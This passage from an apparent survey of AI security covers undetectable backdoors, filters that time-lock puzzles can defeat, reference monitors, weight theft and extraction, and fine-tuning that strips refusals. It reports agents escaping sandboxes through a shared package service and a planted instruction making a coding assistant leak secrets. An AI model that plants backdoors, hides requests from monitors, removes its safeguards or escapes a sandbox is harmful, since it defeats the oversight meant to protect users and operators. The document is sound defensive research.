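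The game trains the model, gives the attacker whatever access the flags allow, and runs INFER on the attacker's final choice of input. The attacker wins if the result violates φ. Another predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as when an attacker who controls all the training data teaches the model that elephants fly and then asks whether they do.

These flags make it possible to state precisely how a failure of information security affects behaviour. Stealing the weights adds see_model to the attacker's access, and the effect is the resulting rise in the best attacker's chance of winning. That chance cannot fall, because the attacker can ignore the weights, but experiments are needed to measure how much it rises.

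### Completeness, security and secrecy

Villa and colleagues separate ordinary performance from resistance to attack. A system is p-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p, whatever efficient procedure chooses the inputs, provided that the procedure has not seen the model. The attacker's advantage is then

Adv = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

The subtraction removes failures that would have happened anyway. A system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε, but ε means little without p. Suppose one model's failure rate rises from 40% to 41% under attack, while another's rises from 1% to 11%. The first has the smaller ε, 0.01 against 0.10, but almost everyone would rather rely on the second.

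Villa and colleagues also prove that a strict form of confidentiality conflicts with completeness. They define confidentiality using a separate game that models membership inference. The attacker picks n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. The game adds one candidate at random, trains a model and shows it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was added. Confidentiality at level ε means that no attacker guesses correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε.

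The proof uses a model that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures. Swap the labels one picture at a time, until every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". Each swap changes one training example, so confidentiality allows it to shift the model's chance of naming a new picture correctly by at most 2ε. All n swaps together shift it by at most 2nε. But a learner that treats the labels as arbitrary names will learn the swapped ones just as well. If it started out correct with probability p, it ends up correct with probability at most 1 − p. Therefore p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε, which gives

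p ≤ 1/2 + nε

If ε is negligible in the cryptographic sense, the model does hardly better than a coin toss. Ordinary privacy targets are much looser. With 50,000 pictures, the bound permits 95% accuracy when ε is 0.000009, which lets the attacker guess correctly 50.0009% of the time. Accuracy and secrecy conflict seriously only when ε is far below 1/n, so the theorem rules out encryption-grade secrecy for every training example but allows weaker protection. The theorem also does not apply to a model that had already learned the words "cat" and "dog" from public pictures. Villa and colleagues advise keeping private records out of the training data, or fine-tuning on them and showing the outputs only to people with permission to see the records.

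### Dividing the work between two models

Because φ is a conjunction, Villa and colleagues can split the work. One model proposes a result that should meet one criterion, and another accepts or rejects it under the other criterion. The email assistant and its classifier have this structure. If the two parts are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the pair's failure rate satisfies

1 − p ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)

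Similarly, an attacker's chance of beating the pair is at most the sum of the chances of beating each part. The proof is a reduction, since anyone who can attack the pair can attack either part alone by simulating the other. If the assistant's drafts fail 3% of the time and the classifier misjudges 2%, the pair fails at most 5% of the time.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Each part must be secure against an attacker with the same kinds of access, so the classifier has to withstand drafts that a hostile person has influenced. Another difficulty is that the system replaces rejected drafts with a blank. If every draft is helpful but contains something harmful, and the classifier correctly rejects them all, the customer receives nothing even though both parts worked perfectly. The inequality then holds only if φ counts a blank reply as acceptable.

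The failure rates add here because each part guards a different criterion, so one failure is enough to violate φ. The sum is a valid upper bound even if the failures are related. Designers who put two barriers in front of the same danger hope the failure rates will multiply, giving a lower overall rate, but this requires the barriers to fail independently.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

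Suppose that a model's trained refusals and a separate classifier each let through 5% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of these requests. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that attackers have learned how to get past both from a leaked file of internal test results. The probability that both fail becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 2.245%, about nine times higher. The table shows what happens when the company then tries to reduce this probability. All the numbers are invented.

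| Design | Probability that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent barriers, no leak | 0.25% |
| The same barriers, with a 2% chance of a leak that opens both | 2.245% |
| Each barrier's own failure rate halved to 2.5% | 2.06% |
| Chance of a leak halved to 1% | 1.25% |
| Third 5% barrier, which the leak also opens | 2.01% |
| Third 5% barrier, which the leak does not open | 0.11% |

Each of the last four rows changes one thing from the second row. Improving the barriers helps little because the leak accounts for almost nine tenths of the failures. Adding a third barrier helps a great deal if it is independent of the leaked file, and very little otherwise.

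Testing the barriers separately would not reveal that their failures are correlated. Each would fail 6.9% of the time, counting failures due to the leak, and squaring that gives a joint failure rate of 0.48%, about a fifth of the true figure. Testing them together would show that when one barrier fails, the other also fails in 33% of cases, although neither failure causes the other.

The factor of nine applies to a single attempt. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past both barriers is 22% without a leak, and the leak raises it only to 24%. Against an attacker who can keep trying, limiting attempts may reduce the risk more than removing the shared cause.

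Something similar happened in the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The company had put its agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs) and restricted their network access. But the agents all used one service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they got around both restrictions by using this service to communicate between sandboxes and to reach the internet.

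### Backdoors that no test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Let h be an honestly trained classifier that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer produces another classifier, h̃, and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage.

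One theorem shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor that a tester cannot detect if the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and flips the model's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the tester's inputs never set off the backdoor. A person who read the model's code might notice the checker but still could not find an input that triggers it.

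A stronger theorem covers a tester who has the weights and the training data. It concerns a simple network whose hidden units compute cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Here ⟨g, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the input's entries, and training draws g and b at random. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws g and b from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit's output changes sign, and so does the answer. Detecting the regularity is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding a planted cluster in a random graph.

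These networks have a single hidden layer and are far simpler than a language model. Anyone who sees an altered input beside the original can also find the cosine backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Whether this backdoor can be made to survive further training is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor can, because anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

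The bank therefore cannot make up for an untrustworthy supplier by testing the model's behaviour, however thoroughly. It has other defences that do not require finding the backdoor. It can demand proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers, although producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. It can also add random noise to copies of each input and average the model's answers. Averaging neutralises changes to the input that would trigger the backdoor if they are small compared with the noise, but it reduces accuracy, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to respond to larger changes.

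### Prompts and outputs that no filter can judge

A company that distrusts a model might screen its prompts and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that cannot see inside the model. Its main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model and must let ordinary prompts through. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

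The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors working at once. In the best-known design, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without p and q, the only known way is to square t times in succession. The maker, who knows p and q, can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For a small example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 3 and t = 10, so that n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. The solver squares ten times, while the maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, then divides 3⁴ = 81 by 77 to get the answer, which is also a remainder of 4.

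The proof then has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A program that generates varied text needs random digits to make its choices. The attacker supplies these digits instead, and the program writes what looks like an ordinary prompt.
3. The specially built model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter does not have time to do the same.

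If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). A related limit applies to filters that rewrite prompts, because an attacker can make a hidden request as hard to remove as a robust watermark.

For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that, for any model, there are a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Villa and colleagues object that the second model and the measure of harm are designed as a pair and communicate through a hidden channel that the filter cannot read, which they consider incompatible with completeness. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not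 rule out catching a plainly written recipe for a weapon. It is relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

Ball and colleagues also accept that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but reply that flaws that once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. A company that trained its own model has good reason to think it contains no puzzle solver, but a company that bought its model may have no way to check. A milder imbalance can arise without sabotage. Villa and colleagues point out that models can understand rare languages and unusual encodings that their safety training barely covered, and a filter trained on plain English may miss these too.

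Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no fast external filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusions that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment and that external filters cannot make a system safe. A filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model, and tests of deployed classifiers measure how many attacks they stop.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

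These theorems would no longer apply if their assumptions turned out to be false. In October and November 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs about which problems are hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, as did work by OpenAI. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that this does not prove that P equals NP, a result that would rule out one-way functions.

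The backdoor theorems, and the filter theorems that use keys, assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial, for example if its running time grows as 2^√n. The refutation therefore does not contradict these assumptions, though it may affect how long keys need to be. Time-lock puzzles assume instead that repeated squaring has no shortcut, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not provide one.

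The November results concern lattices, and the white-box backdoor depends on lattice problems. An internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that two standard problems of this kind, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security firm Trail of Bits, that it does not break lattice-based cryptography.

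The cosine backdoor relies on lattices without the special structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on these unstructured lattices and that Anthropic's other findings strengthen their theoretical foundation. The assumption behind the backdoor is therefore somewhat better supported than before. Some newer time-lock puzzles use problems from the same family, and any that relied on structured lattices could no longer be considered resistant to quantum computers. The repeated-squaring puzzle was never resistant, because a large quantum computer could factor n.

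### Enforcing rules on an untrusted model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a reference monitor, which decides whether the policy allows a requested action, such as opening a file or sending a message to a given address. This is easier than judging what a text means, as a filter has to do. The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The base also includes the operating system, the sandbox and the policy itself, but not the model.

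The approach is much older than language models. Papernot reviews machine learning in light of design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Papernot adds that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it.

The monitor prevents every forbidden action if all actions pass through it, the model cannot alter it, and it applies the policy correctly. This guarantee does not depend on how the model chooses its actions. A backdoor or a disguised prompt can change which actions the model attempts, but the monitor will still block any that the policy forbids.

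The drawback is that a fault in the trusted base can compromise the whole system at once. The trusted base corresponds to the leak in the arithmetic above. Designers accept this risk deliberately, and they keep the base small so that they can check it thoroughly. At OpenAI, the package service had in effect become part of the base, because it could make requests to the internet on the agents' behalf without a proper check.

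A second language model used as the monitor could understand requests in context, but it could also make mistakes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

### Why the policy may still be wrong

A formal guarantee covers only the policy as written. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but its rules let one network-testing command run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a planted instruction could make the assistant leak secrets through that command. A monitor that enforced those rules perfectly would have allowed the leak.

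A developer can write the policy for an ordinary app once because the app does a fixed set of jobs, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, who tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the job is done. The right policy lets the agent do nothing except open that issue's page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By then the agent has read text from the page that an attacker may have written, so letting it work out its own new permissions is risky. Clearing its memory first would be safer but would discard useful context.

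Rules about information are harder still. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, such as "private", and stops labelled data from reaching places it isn't allowed to go. A language model mixes all its inputs, so the cautious approach is to give each output all the labels of its inputs. Almost all data soon carries every label, which may prevent agents from finishing legitimate tasks.

Someone also has to translate what people want into rules that a monitor can apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes judging the translation by whether the written wishes and the formal policy allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the system can reach. No program can check this with certainty, because words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context. If a customer tells the email assistant to send a contract to "the accountant" and the address book lists two, the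 policy may allow the wrong one, and a monitor could still enforce it perfectly.

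## Experiments on what an attacker gains from stolen or copied models

A thief who runs stolen weights on a private machine avoids the company's filters and permission checks, because those run on the company's own systems. That needs no experiment to confirm, but two other questions do need experiments: how easily a thief can remove the model's refusals, and how much a private copy helps someone attack the version the company still runs.

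Researchers seldom have stolen models to study, so they mostly use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. With the weights, researchers can do what a thief could do with a stolen model.

### What comes with the weights and what stays behind

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why attackers want to steal weights. Weights are the product of the data, computing power and know-how that went into training, so a thief gets the trained model without paying to train it, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. To use the model, the thief needs enough computing power to run it and needs to know its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief can also try to train the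 copy to stop refusing requests, in private and with no limit on attempts.

Theft is one of four kinds of access that people often run together in this debate.

| Kind of access | What the attacker has | The company's filters and monitoring | Refusals trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full theft | Every weight | Absent from the copy | Open to removal |
| Partial extraction | Some of the weights, or an imitation built from the model's answers | Cover the queries, but not the imitation | Unchanged in the original |
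| Fine-tuning service | The right to have the company train a version of the model on the customer's examples | Still available | Open to removal, within the service's limits |
| Deliberate open release | Every weight, as does everyone else | Absent unless each user adds some | Open to removal by anyone |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably stop attackers in one of these classes.

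| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers and never on staff devices, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
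| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights cut off from outside networks except in production use, eight independent layers |

A company has to guard every route a thief could take, because strong security in one place does not make up for a gap in another. Even if its main servers are perfectly secure, a thief could steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

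The largest models are harder to steal because their weights take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than eleven days. But the experts disagreed sharply about limiting the rate at which data can leave. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

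RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to set out specific requirements for that level. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also prioritised some of the hardware needed for SL5. They ranked confidential computing, which protects the weights inside special hardware even while the model is running, as the fourth most important project in AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights as the eighth.

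Methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out a parallel five-level scale for the techniques that developers use to improve their models, with 44 routes of attack. An employee can give away a technique in a brief conversation, which limits on copying large files would not prevent.

### Imitating a model from its answers

An attacker can get some of the benefits of stealing a model without breaking in. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, first released in 2016. They had MetaMind, a commercial machine learning service, train a model to recognise handwritten digits. They then attacked it as outsiders who could submit images and see only the label the model gave each one.

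The team started with 150 images and trained a substitute model on MetaMind's labels. The team then generated new images where the substitute's answers were most sensitive to small changes, had MetaMind label them, and retrained the substitute. After 6,400 queries, the substitute still read only about 81% of test digits correctly. But when the team altered images to fool the substitute, MetaMind's model also misread 84% of them. Similar attacks using only 800 queries made models hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96% and 89% of altered images.

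This is direct evidence that leaked information can weaken a model's behaviour, because the attackers used what they learned about the model to make the original fail. However, the task was very simple, with ten possible answers, and nobody was watching for suspicious queries.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed jailbreaks on open-weight language models and tested them on hosted chatbots. The jailbreaks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain part of the difference. If jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, a stolen copy should be the best place to develop them, since it starts out identical to its target.

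Attackers may also imitate a model to gain its abilities rather than to find weaknesses in it. AI companies have reported large campaigns to copy their chatbots for this purpose.

### Extracting exact weights from a hosted model

A substitute imitates a model's behaviour but contains none of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered exact information about the last layer of several commercial models without imitating their behaviour.

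A language model scores every token in its vocabulary to decide which should come next. Its last step is a multiplication:

z = W g(x)

Here x is the input text, g(x) is the list of h numbers that the earlier layers compute, and W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token. The result z contains one score per token. A vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

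Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, h is 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If g(x) = (a, b), the scores are a, b and a + b. An attacker who sees enough sets of scores will notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two. This reveals h and how the rows of W relate to each other. On a real model, the attacker collects more than h sets of scores and uses standard linear algebra to count how many are linearly independent, which gives h. The same calculation recovers W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

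The team recovered this whole layer from two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. Ada's layer contains about 51 million numbers. The team also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that extracting its full layer would cost less than $2,000.

The attack relied on features that showed customers the probabilities of likely tokens and let them adjust token scores. After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services in ways that made the attack harder or more expensive. RAND's experts, whose views appeared the same year, mostly agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including model extraction, was very uncertain.

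Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would call this a partial read of the weights. It does not give the attacker a working model, because the earlier layers remain secret. The team did not use it to remove a refusal or get past a filter, so the experiment shows a failure of information security but does not show any effect on the other two components.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Someone who can train the model has a much easier task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had both learned to refuse harmful requests. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, but the researchers could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and OpenAI trains and hosts the model.

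The team fine-tuned each model on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tried 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the ten-example attack on OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. Even fine-tuning on a standard set of harmless instructions raised Llama 2's rate to 16%.

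So few examples can hardly teach a model much chemistry or programming. They mostly change whether it uses what it already knows. An intruder who steals a model's weights can therefore remove its refusals with very little training and use abilities that took months of training to build.

Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples could still remove such safeguards within minutes. The computing power needed is well below the EU guidelines' threshold for a significant modification, so people who remove refusals do not take on a model provider's legal duties.

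Companies that offer fine-tuning can screen the examples that customers upload. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers disguised harmful training data well enough to pass that screening. But the company still hosts the altered model, so it can check the model's answers and close the customer's account, neither of which it can do with a stolen copy.

### Defences that are meant to survive fine-tuning

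Tamper resistance measures how much work an attacker must do to undo a safeguard built into a model's weights. One defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing after them. Developers of such defences have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, independent testers found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

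TamperBench is meant to make these tests comparable. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five models with added defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings to find the most damaging one. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

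The attacked model also had to keep at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, an attack can look more successful than it is. Unrestricted fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B comply readily, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it might not be much help to a criminal.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack that met the rule. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached 0.86 and 0.93. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on one Llama model, but it also reduced that model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The score fell partly because the model didn't follow the required answer format, but it also got more questions wrong.

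The team then applied seven defences to three models each and found none that withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Some did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, a defence called Booster, after tuning, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A company could impose similar limits on customers of its fine-tuning service, so such a defence may still be useful there even if it would not stop someone who had stolen the model.

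Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that two of these defences can fail even without fine-tuning.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in 2025) on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats from some of the training sets. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which amounted to 8% to 9% of the documents. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the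 computing power needed for training.

The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats, they did no better than chance when they had to complete the answer without seeing a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the subjects that had been filtered out. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the comparison defences withstood.

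O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the deliberately harmless public dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if a person or a tool such as web search puts it in the prompt. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering also does not seem to prevent general bad behaviour such as abusive language, which doesn't depend on rare facts. The experiments used fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions rather than real tasks.

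In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter out individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few unwanted passages. They report that most leading developers already do some basic filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion weights. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text, then every 50 steps of normal training they took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest model, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering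 alone and 2.09 million after the added suppression, about 20 times as many. For the smallest, the attacker needed only three times as many. General text prediction worsened only slightly, but the models did noticeably worse on biology, which overlaps with medicine.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's failed after 100,000, but these figures are not directly comparable because the teams used different tests. The first team tested whether a model could answer questions, and the second tested how well it predicted medical text, which probably improves as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style. A claim that a model "resists" some number of tokens therefore means little unless it names the measure. Even the 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model.

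### Why the same model can be easier or harder to retrain

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and questioned whether filtering caused their resistance to tampering. They start from the fact that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b. The output is 1 when a = b = 1, and also when a = 4 and b = 1/4. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so one small step changes the output by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the second version learns about eight times as fast.

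An attacker who has the weights can make this kind of change with little compute before training. Rosati and colleagues did so with the strongly filtered model, then trained it for 293 steps on questions about biological threats. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs. They made the slowed version of the unfiltered model by rescaling it in the other direction.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
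|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On new questions, rescaling the weights recovered more than half of the filtered model's lost accuracy, but the model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points. These results support a more moderate conclusion than that of Rosati and colleagues, who write that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. The six-point gap is uncertain because there were only three runs, and the test was short compared with the 10,000 steps in the original work.

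Their theoretical result is firmer. They prove that no measure of how much harmful information a model contains can, by itself, guarantee that retraining will be slow. In one constructed example, the model contains no such information but recovers the ability in a single step. To guarantee slow retraining, a developer would have to show that every equivalent version of the model is slow to learn. Attackers could also reduce the factor of 20 reported for suppression during training by rescaling the weights first.

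### Whether restricting weights reduces risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should release weights openly only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Nobody can recall published weights, and licences are hard to enforce. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes. The experiments on fine-tuning support this position, because a developer who publishes a capable model must assume some users will remove its refusals.

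Gomes replies that restricting access may move risk elsewhere rather than reduce it, because people who cannot get a model openly may turn to foreign providers or informal channels with less oversight. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also points out that few countries have the hardware to train large models, so downloading weights is one of the main ways the others can build their own AI systems.

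These examples show that people evade restrictions on chips and office chatbots. Supporting the argument would take evidence that people who wanted to misuse a withheld model found an equally capable one elsewhere. Whether they can depends partly on how far open models lag behind. In a 2024 report cited by Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the most advanced closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. If open models keep catching up, withholding weights mainly delays misuse. A delay of a few months could still matter a great deal if defenders use it to repair the software flaws that a new model can find.

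Gomes's claim also applies only to restriction without a supervised alternative. Gomes expects that subsidised, monitored cloud access would keep more activity where somebody can audit it.

This disagreement is about deliberate release and is no reason for a company to guard its unreleased weights poorly. Open release benefits researchers and countries without much computing power, whereas a stolen model goes to whoever is best at breaking in, and the company may not know it was stolen.

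### The likelihood of theft

All of these experiments begin after the attacker already has the weights, an account or a stream of answers. The expected harm from theft is roughly

P(theft) × P(misuse, given theft) × harm from misuse

Fine-tuning experiments are relevant to the second factor because they show that trained refusals would rarely stop a thief who wanted to misuse the model. They provide no information about the first factor or about a thief's motives. A commercial rival, for example, might steal a model to sell its services rather than to build a weapon.

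RAND's table of feasibility scores is the closest thing to an estimate of the first factor. For each of the 38 routes and each class of attacker, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed. Repeated attempts raise the odds. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about state attackers than about amateurs and criminals. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

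Counting known incidents would not settle the matter, because RAND's national security experts said the great majority of advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. However, RAND's scores generally assume a target with only SL1 protection, so a well-defended company should face lower odds than the scores suggest. How much lower depends on the company's actual security level, which outsiders often cannot check.

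## Experiments linking a model's behaviour to the privacy of its training data

A model's weights carry traces of its training examples and are used to produce every output. Someone who can only query a hospital's diagnostic model may therefore learn something about the patients whose records it was trained on, even if those records are stored on a secure server. The leaked information comes from the training data, whereas an email assistant that forwards someone's mail leaks data it is currently handling. How much training data a model leaks depends largely on how much it has memorised.

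### Overfitting, memorisation and membership inference

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new ones, and researchers measure overfitting as the gap between the two accuracies. Memorisation concerns a single record. For a classifier, a common measure is

mem(i) = P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | trained with record i) − P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | trained without record i)

Here xᵢ is the record's input, yᵢ is its label and f is the trained model. If an odd photograph of a ship gets the right label 95% of the time when it was in the training data and 15% of the time when it wasn't, its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) uses small artificial datasets to show that overfitting and memorisation can each occur without the other.

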